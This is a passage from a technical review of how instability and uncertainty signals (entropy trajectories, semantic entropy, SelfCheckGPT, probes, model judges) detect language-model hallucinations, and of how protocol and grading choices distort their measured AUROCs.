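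Fine-tuning changed how well the signals detected errors more than it changed accuracy. On NQ-Open, three efficient fine-tuning methods raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points across three models. On the same questions, the AUROC of the whole answer's probability rose by an average of 0.07 for the Llama model. The largest average AUROC gain in the study was 0.14, for SelfCheckGPT with a Qwen model on SQuAD. However, mean token entropy became slightly worse at detecting the Llama model's errors on two datasets.

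The gains tended to come with less variation in answer length, but Hu and colleagues could not reproduce them by prompting the original models to write short answers. Whatever the cause, a company that validated a signal on a base model has to test it again after fine-tuning, even if accuracy has barely changed.

### Instability from missing context

Some settings that affect stability are outside the model. A company that asks a model questions about long documents often gives it only an excerpt, and if the excerpt omits the answer, the model has to guess.

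*What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) introduces Probity, a benchmark of 470 items built from real venture-financing filings. Each item pairs a document with a question about one provision. Each of twelve model configurations answered every item 20 times at temperature 0.7. Alam standardized the answers, so that "$1,250,000" and "1250000" counted as the same, and called an item unstable for a configuration if any of its 20 answers differed.

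When the excerpt stated the answer, 8.5% of model-item pairs were unstable (95% interval 7.1% to 10.2%), compared with 26.4% (22.5% to 30.6%) when it did not. The overall rate therefore depends partly on how the excerpts were cut, not only on the models.

But an excerpt can contain the information needed for an answer without stating the answer itself. In a separate check, Alam looked for the quotation that supported each reference answer and flagged 36 items where it was absent from the source or the excerpt. For 17 of these, the evidence was missing from the excerpt, and 33.8% of the pairs were unstable. For another 17, the excerpt contained every number needed but the model had to calculate the answer, and 18.6% of the pairs were unstable. The rate for the 427 items in the main analysis was 8.7%, so arithmetic accounts for part of the difference.

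Alam predicted, in a registration made before the test, that instability would fall below a set threshold if the excerpts included the missing evidence. He re-cut the excerpts for ten items to include it. Instability fell by 5.8 percentage points, with an interval from a rise of 4.9 to a fall of 16.5, but not below the threshold. He therefore describes the link between missing evidence and instability as only a correlation. Ten items are too few to rule out a sizeable benefit, but a company can't assume from this result that longer excerpts will make its answers stable.

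The choice of models also affects the pooled rate. Two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model produced about two-thirds of the unstable pairs among the 427 items. Without those two models, the rate was 3.6% for those items and 14.4% for the flagged ones. The number of runs also matters because one deviation is enough to make an item unstable, so a test with 20 runs will count more items as unstable than a test with five.

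### A claim about steadily falling entropy

The most thorough evidence on protocol choices comes from an attempt to reproduce a finding about reasoning chains. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, proposed watching how a model's uncertainty about its final answer changes as it works through a problem. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate one chain of reasoning at temperature 0.1, with a limit of 512 tokens.
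2. Split it into steps at markers such as "Step 2:", or at blank lines or sentences if there are no markers.
3. After each step, let the model complete the solution five times from that point, at temperature 0.7 and with at most 150 tokens.
4. Extract the final number from each completion and compute the entropy of the five answers. This gives a series H_0, H_1, …, H_N.
5. Call the chain monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats, so that H_{k+1} ≤ H_k + 0.01 at every step.
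6. Compute the total fall, C = H_0 − H_N.

Suppose the five answers split 2–2–1 after the first step, then 3–2, then 4–1, and finally all agree. The entropies are 1.05, 0.67, 0.50 and 0, so the chain is monotone and the total fall is 1.05. If the two middle steps swap, the total fall is still 1.05, but the entropy rises once and the chain fails the test. A chain whose answers agree at every step also counts as monotone, although its entropy never falls.

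Zhao ran the procedure on 300 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model was right on 68.8% of the monotone chains and 46.8% of the others, a gap of 21.9 percentage points. The total decline had a rank correlation with correctness of only −0.06. Zhao concluded that a steady decline predicts correctness and the size of the decline does not. The gap was 11.5 points on the full GSM8K test set and 33.3 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. A Mistral model had a gap of 34.7 points on 300 GSM8K problems.

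The first of these figures came from an odd run, in which the model got 63% of the 300 problems right but about 89.5% of the full test set from which Zhao had drawn them at random. Chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not 26. Three more runs of 300 problems, with other seeds, gave gaps in the same direction of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, all well below 21.9.

Zhao also varied the temperature of the completions. The gaps were 23.1, 16.6, 21.9 and 14.4 points at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. They show no clear trend, and the interval around the 21.9-point gap runs from 9.5 to 34.3, so the sweep can't identify a best temperature. The gap stayed at 21 to 23 points when Zhao used three or ten completions instead of five, but memory errors removed 88 problems from the run with ten, so it did not cover the same set.

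A simpler method was slightly more accurate and used fewer tokens. The stepwise method produced monotone chains for 73.7% of the 300 problems, and 68.8% of those answers were right. Zhao also generated three complete chains per problem and accepted the same share of answers, choosing those with the highest agreement. Of these, 70.6% were right. The three chains used about 830 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,500 for the stepwise method.

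### The reproduction

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) tested the claim on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets with four open models. He preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and success criteria before the main runs. The reference model was Qwen2.5-7B, the model from the original study. The others were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1.

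| Model | Dataset | Monotone chains | Accuracy gap (points) | Rank correlation of total fall with correctness | AUROC of monotone flag | AUROC of final-step entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 56% | 9.6 | −0.018 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 15% | 27.5 | +0.414 | 0.569 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 69% | 20.7 | +0.030 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 30% | 7.5 | +0.163 | 0.601 | 0.701 |
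| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 51% | 21.9 | +0.126 | 0.667 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 16% | 21.9 | +0.370 | 0.568 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | GSM8K | 1.3% | 48.9 | +0.459 | 0.514 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | MATH-500 | 0.6% | 10.0 | +0.379 | 0.502 | 0.786 |

The part of the claim about steady decline held up. On the anchor model, the gaps were close to Zhao's 11.5 and 33.3 points for the full datasets. The gap was also clearly above zero in all six combinations with the ordinary models. Counting the rises worked in all eight combinations. On GSM8K with the anchor model, accuracy was 89% with no rises, 84% with one, 70% with two and 47% with three or more. The size of the largest rise added little, as Zhao also found.

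The other half held only in part. The total fall in entropy was unrelated to correctness for the anchor model on GSM8K, the only setting where Zhao had measured it. For the same model on MATH-500, the total fall had a correlation of +0.414 with correctness. Difficulty may explain the difference. On an easy problem, the five completions can agree from the start, which leaves entropy little room to fall, and the answer is usually right. On a hard problem, entropy nearly always starts high, so the size of the fall depends mostly on whether the completions agree by the end.

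The monotone flag was nearly useless for the distilled model because it fired on only 17 of 1,319 chains for GSM8K and 3 of 500 for MATH-500. The accuracy gaps for this model therefore rest on very little data, and the interval for the MATH-500 gap runs from −26 to +78 points.

Much of this could be sampling noise in the entropies. Suppose that at every point in a chain the model would give one number 80% of the time and another 20%. Its uncertainty stays constant, but the measured entropy varies because it is estimated from five completions. The chance that the measured values never rise is 38% for a chain with three points, 9% for five and 0.4% for nine. The distilled model's chains had a median of eight points on GSM8K and nine on MATH-500, so an unsettled chain would almost always fail the test by chance.

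This test may not suit the way entropy changes in reasoning models. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) averaged the answer entropy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking over 100 problems and found that it stayed high for a while and then dropped abruptly. During a long, noisy plateau, entropy can rise many times before the model reaches a sound conclusion.

The flag's results are also hard to reproduce. Cochran generated the anchor's MATH-500 chains twice, the second time with a higher token limit, and the two flags agreed on 83% of the problems. Two unrelated flags that each fire on about 15% of chains would agree on 75%. The published rates imply that only about 42% of the problems flagged in one run were also flagged in the other. The change in token limit may explain some of the disagreement, but an auditor could hardly rely on such a flag for a single answer.

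Final-step entropy, which needs only the last set of five completions, had a higher AUROC than the flag in all eight combinations. This comparison was not in the registered plan, and it somewhat favors entropy because a yes-or-no flag can't rank the chains within each group. But final-step entropy also had a higher AUROC than the number of rises, which can rank them, in seven of the eight. Cochran also compared entropy with the flag on Zhao's measure, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. Entropy did better in six or seven combinations, depending on how much of the curve he included. The anchor on GSM8K, the combination closest to Zhao's original set-up, was an exception either way. For most uses, final-step entropy is probably a better signal than the path the entropy took.

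### How the protocol shaped the numbers

Cochran's protocol differed from Zhao's in seven documented ways, and he measured the effect of several of them.

The token limit cut off many chains before they reached an answer. On MATH-500, a limit of 512 tokens truncated 45% of the anchor's chains, 600 truncated 36%, 1,280 truncated 3% and 4,096 truncated 0.4%. The median length was about 470 tokens at each of the first three limits, so the median would not have revealed the problem. The main runs used the 600-token limit, under which the distilled model got only 34% of GSM8K right. Cochran attributes that score to truncation, not to the model's ability.

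Truncation could have created the correlation of +0.414. A chain cut off partway still has high entropy, so its total fall in entropy is small, and hard problems produce both long chains and wrong answers. To test this, Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens and ran the anchor again. The interval for the correlation rose from 0.34–0.49 to 0.42–0.57, whereas it should have fallen if truncation had created the correlation.

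The rule for splitting chains into steps caused a different problem. Cochran prompted the model to put each step on its own line, but his software split chains only at blank lines. Mistral often left no blank lines between steps, so the software treated the whole solution as one step. As a result, Cochran had to exclude 14% of Mistral's GSM8K problems, compared with 0.2% of Llama's. Across 100 problems examined per model, splitting at blank lines gave a median of two steps for Mistral's GSM8K chains, while splitting at every line break would have given eight. For the anchor's MATH-500 chains, the medians were seven and 25.

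Chains with fewer steps have fewer chances for a rise, so the rule partly explains Mistral's high share of monotone chains. Zhao's marker-based splitting excluded no steps in the 300-problem run.

Cochran also capped the number of steps at eight to save computation. About half of the anchor's MATH-500 chains had at least eight, and for longer ones the last step included all the remaining text. Final-step entropy is therefore measured at different points in different chains. Also, if the text already contained its final answer, the model usually had nothing to add, so no completions came back and the software used the previous step's entropy. This happened in 65 of 67 finished chains and in none of the 33 truncated ones.

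Temperature affected chain length less than Cochran had feared. He generated the main chains at 0.7, whereas Zhao used 0.1. A 512-token limit truncated 45.0% and 44.8% of chains at the two temperatures, and the median lengths were 471 and 476 tokens. It is still unknown whether chains of equal length settle on an answer differently at the two temperatures.

The definition of a correct answer had the largest effect on the comparison between signals. Zhao seems to have graded the answer in the chain. Cochran graded the most common answer among the five completions sampled after the last step and computed the final-step entropy from the same five, so the same sampling noise affects both the grade and the signal. Suppose the chain reaches the right answer, but three of the five completions happen to give the same wrong number and two give the right one. The grade is "wrong" and the entropy is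 high, so the signal is credited with detecting an error that the chain didn't make.

Cochran checked the effect of the shared sample on 100 of the anchor's MATH-500 problems for which he had kept the text. Grading the chain's own answer agreed with the original grade on 85% of the problems. The AUROC of final-step entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the number of rises stayed at 0.660 and the flag at 0.541. Two-thirds of final-step entropy's lead over the number of rises came from the shared sample, and with only 100 problems the rest could be chance. The correlation between the total fall and correctness dropped only from 0.350 to 0.315, so the shared sample does not explain that result. Farquhar and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing a separate answer to grade.

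A grader can distort results even when the samples are separate. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, was at least 0.5. With the usual balanced formula, "It starts in June" scores 0.4 against the reference "June" and counts as a hallucination, while "Winter begins in December" scores 0.75 against "Winter begins in June" and counts as correct. Hu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the grader, and it matched a panel of five people on 99 of 100 TriviaQA answers.

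The handling of ties changed one of Cochran's conclusions. He trained a filter on the number of rises and the agreement among the last five completions, and planned to compare it with the flag at equal coverage. But so many chains had identical scores that on MATH-500 the software accepted 32.5% of the anchor's chains instead of 11%, and the filter's advantage was not statistically significant. After he broke the ties at random to match the coverage exactly, the filter's selective risk was 15.5 points lower than the flag's (interval 2.7 to 31.3). He chose the tie rule after seeing the first result, which weakens the evidence a little, although the rule doesn't use the grades.

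Some robustness checks had little chance of failing. Zhao reported that the gap stayed at exactly 21.9 points when the tolerance for a rise varied from 0 to 0.10 nats. Entropy computed from five completions can take only a few values, and in Cochran's data just 1.9% of the rises were 0.10 nats or smaller, so changing the tolerance within that range reclassifies almost nothing.

Zhao suggested using only the first two changes in entropy, which recovered 76% of the accuracy gap on the original 300 problems. This worked less well when Cochran tested the same model on the full datasets, recovering 50% of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500.

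### Settings to vary before relying on a signal

These results suggest a few things to vary before a company acts on an instability signal or an auditor accepts one. Some of these checks can reuse stored text, so it is worth keeping every chain and completion. Cochran kept only the derived statistics from his main runs, so he could not regrade the full set later.

| Setting | What to try | New text needed? |
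|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The value users get, 1.0, and one other | Yes |
| Seed | At least three complete repeats | Yes |
| Number of answers | Half as many and twice as many | Only for the larger number |
| Token limit and step cap | Raise both until hardly any chain reaches either | Yes |
| Rule for splitting steps | Markers, line breaks, sentences | New completions only |
| Grading | An answer that played no part in the signal; a second grader | Usually not |
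| Supplied context | Separate results for questions whose answer is in the text and those whose answer is not | No |

Trying two alternatives for each of seven settings takes 15 runs if the engineer changes one setting at a time, compared with 2,187 for every combination. The token limit and step cap belong in one row because a higher token limit produces longer chains, more of which reach the cap. At least the seed and temperature checks need repeating after a new model version or a round of fine-tuning.

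Each run should use the same graded questions, with enough wrong answers to measure a difference. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.70 from 100 right and 100 wrong answers has a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.77. With 1,000 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.68 to 0.72. To compare two settings, the engineer can resample the questions many times and compute the difference in AUROC each time. This is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because the same hard questions affect both settings.

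If changing a setting moves the AUROC no more than changing the seed does, the engineer can reasonably treat the signal as insensitive to that setting. If the AUROC moves more, any claim about the signal should name the setting, and the company should use the value it tested. It is more serious if higher instability is associated with wrong answers under one reasonable protocol and with right answers under another. In that case, the company should not use the signal for that task until someone has found out why.

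## How well instability predicts hallucination

The number of errors an instability signal can find depends mostly on why the model makes them. A model that hasn't learned a fact tends to spread its probability over several plausible answers, so the missing fact causes both the errors and the instability.

This reasoning applies to guesses but not to stable errors. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) make the same distinction in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, where they expect guesses to change with the form of the prompt and learned errors to persist.

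The mix of errors limits the AUROC that a signal can reach. Suppose that a share s of the wrong answers are stable errors with the same signal values as right answers, so the AUROC for them is 0.5. Even if the signal ranks every other wrong answer above every right one, the overall AUROC is only:

AUROC = 0.5 × s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 − s/2

If 60% of errors are stable, the maximum AUROC is 0.70. That score could therefore come from a perfect detector of guesses or a mediocre detector of all errors.

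### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Studies of different signals usually use different models, prompts and grading, so their AUROCs are hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, across 17 datasets. They drew five extra answers per question at temperature 1.0. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the researchers excluded the abstentions.

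The table shows AUROCs for six of the detectors, averaged over the four models. "Self-evaluation" is the probability the model assigns to "False" when it judges its own answer. The last row is SAPLMA, a classifier that needs graded answers for training and access to the model's hidden states.

| Detector | Questions | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
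| Confidence the model states | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using entailment | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Trained classifier on hidden states | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Perplexity, which needs only one answer, did about as well as SelfCheckGPT on most tasks. Li and colleagues also found that repeated sampling consistently took more computation but did not consistently improve detection. None of these detectors did much better than chance on summaries.

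The averages hide large differences between models. On maths, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.81 with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.61 with Qwen3-14B. Detectors that use a model's internal states did not always do better than those that use only text. With Llama-3.2-3B, both kinds averaged 0.66 across all tasks.

Semantic entropy scored much lower in Li and colleagues' tests than the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues drew half as many answers and included multiple-choice questions and long solutions. Two long solutions to a maths problem rarely entail each other in every detail, so the software may have put nearly every solution in its own group. Comparing only the final numbers would avoid this.

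Two features of the published results call for caution. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main comparison is below 0.50, although dozens are within 0.03 of it. Some weak detectors should fall below 0.50 by chance, so the benchmark may reverse the scores of those that do, which would inflate their AUROCs. Also, for Qwen3-8B, perplexity and a length-adjusted entropy have identical values to two decimal places on four of the eight kinds of task, which looks like a copying error.

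### Combining token and meaning signals

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers fall into one group, whether they are right or wrong. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, this happened for 39% of the hallucinated answers on AmbigQA and 99% of those on a set of synthetic financial texts. Token probabilities can still vary in these cases. Pawar and colleagues measured this with a score called TopK, which adds two quantities:

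TopK = mean token entropy over all sampled answers + variance between answers of their mean log probability

Among questions whose answers formed a single group, hallucinations had a higher median TopK score than other answers on six of seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for the other answers. Token probabilities therefore help detect some of the errors that semantic entropy misses, but they also miss many.

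The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4, the most recent model in the study, on the six datasets with at least 150 questions. "Graded similarity" is a version of semantic entropy that uses how similar the answers are, without sorting them into groups. The last column gives AUROCs for a classifier trained on both kinds of signal.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | Combined classifier |
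|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| Synthetic financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.660 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.808 |

The results for cheques and financial texts suggest that grouping caused part of the failure. The software grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Changing one digit in an amount barely changes its embedding, so different amounts can fall into the same group. Graded similarity did far better on both datasets, which implies that the answers did vary. An auditor who sees a semantic entropy of zero should look at the answers before concluding that they agree. Exact comparison is safer for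 amounts and dates.

TopK did surprisingly well on GPT-5.4, given that the service returned only one candidate token per step. This made the entropy term zero, so the score came entirely from differences in log probability between answers. In a separate test on the finance and law questions, though, using three candidates instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721.

The combined classifiers had the top score, or tied for it, in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset, and the best of them was within 0.05 of the top score in 20. They are therefore a sensible default for a company with graded examples. However, the confidence intervals are wide, and on every dataset the top method's interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

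### Internal signals for reasoning

A model can also assess its own finished reasoning. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models solve maths problems and then output "YES" or "NO" for whether each solution was correct. They compared two scores from this judging step. The judge score is the probability of "YES" divided by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". The probe score comes from a small neural network trained on graded solutions. Its input is the activations of 32 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text. Neither score measures disagreement between repeated answers, so the study can't show whether resampling would have done better.

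| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | AUROC, judge | AUROC, probe | Errors caught by reviewing 5%, judge | Errors caught by reviewing 5%, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 16% | 17% |
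| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8% | 10% |

For Qwen on GSM8K, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC, but the probe caught more errors when reviewers checked the riskiest 5% of answers. Gulati and Wunder explain this with an identity. If π is the share of wrong answers, the share of errors caught, averaged over every review budget from 0% to 100%, is:

average share caught = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

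For Qwen on GSM8K, this gives about 84% for the judge and 83% for the probe. AUROC weights review budgets of 5% and 80% equally, although hardly any company could afford to review 80% of its answers.

The share of errors caught also needs to be compared with the highest possible share. Llama got 49% of the MATH problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch at most 10% of its errors. The probe reached that limit, which means nearly every answer it flagged was wrong.

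The probe's advantage depended on training it for the task. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and the untrained judge score did better in five of six cases. The runs on the two datasets also used different numerical precision and token limits, so any of these differences could have caused the drop. Gulati and Wunder also warn that the probe may track what the model treats as correct rather than what is correct. If so, it would miss the same confident mistakes that the judge misses.

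### What a pooled score hides

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) measured detection separately for repeated and varying errors. It tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, which begin with masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. Each model answered 200 to 1,050 questions from each of TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, and answered every question three times.

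Darshan and colleagues counted a question as hallucinated if none of its three answers contained an accepted name. They called the error "Ghost" if at least two of the three answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. They then used AUROC to measure how well disagreement between the answers separated each group from the questions with at least one right answer. The table gives the results for TriviaQA. The last column is the average of the two AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the errors.

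| Model | Share of errors that repeat | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Dream 7B | 30% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Disagreement was worse at detecting Dream's varying errors than those of any other model. Its overall AUROC (last column) is still highest on Dream because Dream repeats fewer of its mistakes. A change in pooled AUROC after a model update may therefore reflect a different mix of errors, even if the signal detects each kind as well as before.

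Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two groups is partly circular, because they defined repeated errors by high agreement and then found that disagreement failed to detect them. To reduce this circularity, they kept the groups but measured how much the full texts differed, first in wording and then in embeddings. The gaps shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 for wording and 0.08–0.26 for embeddings, but every interval still excluded zero. This control is limited because three texts that give the same answer will naturally resemble one another.

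In a stricter test with LLaDA, Darshan and colleagues drew 18 answers to each of 50 questions per dataset, sorted the errors using nine of them and measured differences in the other nine. The gap in wording was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA, and the gap in embeddings on PopQA was only 0.02. The difference seems real on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but is doubtful on PopQA.

They also trained a detector on how quickly and confidently the diffusion models settled on each token within a single answer. It detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, which suggests that some of these errors leave traces in the generation process even when the answers agree. The method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, which write from left to right.

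Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer while Dream's wrong answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. For example, when asked for Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, and Dream gave three different wrong titles.

The share of repeated errors also depends on the rule for matching answers. On PopQA, 65% of LLaDA's errors repeated when Darshan and colleagues compared the answers' words, but only 20% did when they required the answers to entail each other.

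### How grading changes a detector's score

AUROC depends on the labels as much as on the signal. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) examined 67 papers on uncertainty signals and found that 61 used automated graders. Only 14 of those 61 checked the grader against human judgements.

Random grading errors make every signal look weaker without favoring any of them. If a share a of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and a share b of those labelled right are actually wrong, then:

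measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.71. The formula requires the grading errors to be unrelated to the signal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors related to the signal can favor some detectors over others.

Answer length often creates a correlation between an instability signal and grading errors. If the reference answer is "June", the correct reply "In Australia winter begins in June because the seasons are reversed" has a ROUGE-L score of only 0.17, so even a grader with a threshold of 0.3 labels it as a hallucination. Total surprisal also tends to rise with length, so a high value for this reply would count as a successful detection even though the reply is correct.

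*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the grading method matters by grading the same answers twice, first with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and then with GPT-4o-mini. The tests covered two models and three datasets. The table gives the AUROCs for NQ-Open. Eigenscore and eRank are signals computed from the model's internal states.

| Signal | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini |
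|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |

When answers were graded with ROUGE-L, eRank was the best signal for both models. When they were graded with GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy was the best for both. The abstract gives the fall in Mistral's perplexity result as 45.9%, but that figure is relative to the lower value, and the fall from the original value is 31%. Regrading can also raise scores, as it did on TriviaQA, where Llama's AUROC for semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

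Three people also labelled 200 Mistral answers, chosen to include many on which the two graders disagreed. They considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini marked. Because of this selection, the figures overstate how often either grader fails in general. They still support using a model as the grader, as does a larger check by Santilli and colleagues, in which four people labelled each of 450 answers.

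The two studies seem to disagree about how well answer length predicts hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple measures of length can rival semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues found that length was competitive when they graded by text overlap or embeddings, but came last when a model graded the answers. Length can also be a real sign of difficulty, since harder problems probably lead to longer solutions. Gulati and Wunder trained a detector on seven surface features of GSM8K solutions, such as character and digit counts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on MATH. They graded final answers by matching them to the reference, so a penalty for long text can't explain this result.

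An engineer can easily check whether an instability signal mostly reflects answer length by computing the AUROC of length alone. If it is close to the signal's AUROC, the engineer should compare answers of similar length and have people grade a sample before concluding that the signal adds information beyond length.

Matching answers against a list of accepted names avoids penalizing long replies but causes other mistakes. Darshan and colleagues searched for accepted names anywhere in the text for Qwen and Llama, so "Tirana" would match "Iran". Matching can also reject correct answers. In one of their published examples, the accepted answer to a question about a fictional school was "Fenn Street School". Llama answered "Fenn St. Secondary Modern" in one of its three attempts, but the question still counted as hallucinated. However, an automated recheck of LLaDA's 1,214 repeated errors found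 that only six were right, so wrongly rejected answers probably had little effect on that group.

Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. Li and colleagues excluded them, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. In one example, Llama said three times that it could not determine a cathedral's religion, and Darshan and colleagues counted this as a repeated hallucination. This labeling would make a model that reliably declines to guess look like one that reliably makes false claims, so a grader should have a separate label for refusals.

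Model graders have weaknesses too. Santilli and colleagues warn that a signal may look more predictive than it is if the same model produces both the signal and the grades, because the two can share errors. They recommend checking a model grader's grades against human grades before using it on a new task.

### Whether a stable error is a hallucination

Even with perfect grading, people would still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, use the term only for instability, meaning that prompts with the same meaning produce different answers. They classify an answer that is wrong every time as "bias or missing knowledge".

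They base this on a standard way of dividing error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Flouro and Chadwick argue that language models need different remedies for bias and variance. Averaging many readings from a clock helps with variance, where the clock is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, but not with bias, where it is always ten minutes fast. Similarly, removing redundant parts of a model may make its answers more consistent, but it can't supply a missing fact. Flouro and Chadwick measure consistency as the agreement rate across several paraphrases of a prompt, with greedy decoding for each one.

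The argument about remedies is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from researchers at SparseTech, a company developing the compression method they tested, and they used only one model, Qwen3-0.6B. Removing 32% of the model's parameters raised agreement from 24% to 56% in the main test. In two smaller tests of 50 prompts each, agreement barely changed on maths (from 0.296 to 0.316) and fell by almost half on factual questions (from 0.440 to 0.232).

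Ganesh and colleagues count stable errors as hallucinations but measure correctness and consistency separately. They put the same multiple-choice questions to 16 models in several forms, for example by shuffling the options or paraphrasing the question. An answer counts as consistent if the model would make the same choice on two randomly chosen forms at least 80% of the time. A 9–1 split over ten forms passes, and an 8–2 split fails.

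Two models with the same accuracy can score very differently on this measure. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% right. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer to 61% of the questions depending on how they were asked, compared with 31% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently gave an unsafe answer, choosing tetracycline for a pregnant woman despite the drug's known risks in pregnancy.

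Ganesh and colleagues then tested how detector scores relate to correctness and consistency. They calculated four scores for each model, including perplexity, entropy and a version of SelfCheckGPT. For each score, they compared the model's averages for right and wrong answers, and then for consistent and inconsistent ones. They used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences were systematic across the 16 models.

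| Dataset | Scores that differed between right and wrong answers | Scores that differed between consistent and inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The table counts differences with a p-value below 0.05. Half of the comparisons between right and wrong answers were significant, so Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that these techniques detect "consistency, not correctness" is too strong. The results fit a more modest claim, that the scores track consistency and detect errors only when wrong answers are also inconsistent. One would expect the scores to fail on TruthfulQA, because it targets common misconceptions and most of the errors on it were consistent.

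The test also has limits. A p-value does not measure how well a score ranks individual answers, and averaging the scores discards much of their information. The models are old by current standards, and they chose answers from a list rather than writing them freely.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that letting models consult Wikipedia increased the number of consistently correct answers, but made some consistent errors inconsistent because different phrasings retrieved different documents. Adding retrieval could therefore raise a detector's AUROC simply by making the remaining errors less stable.

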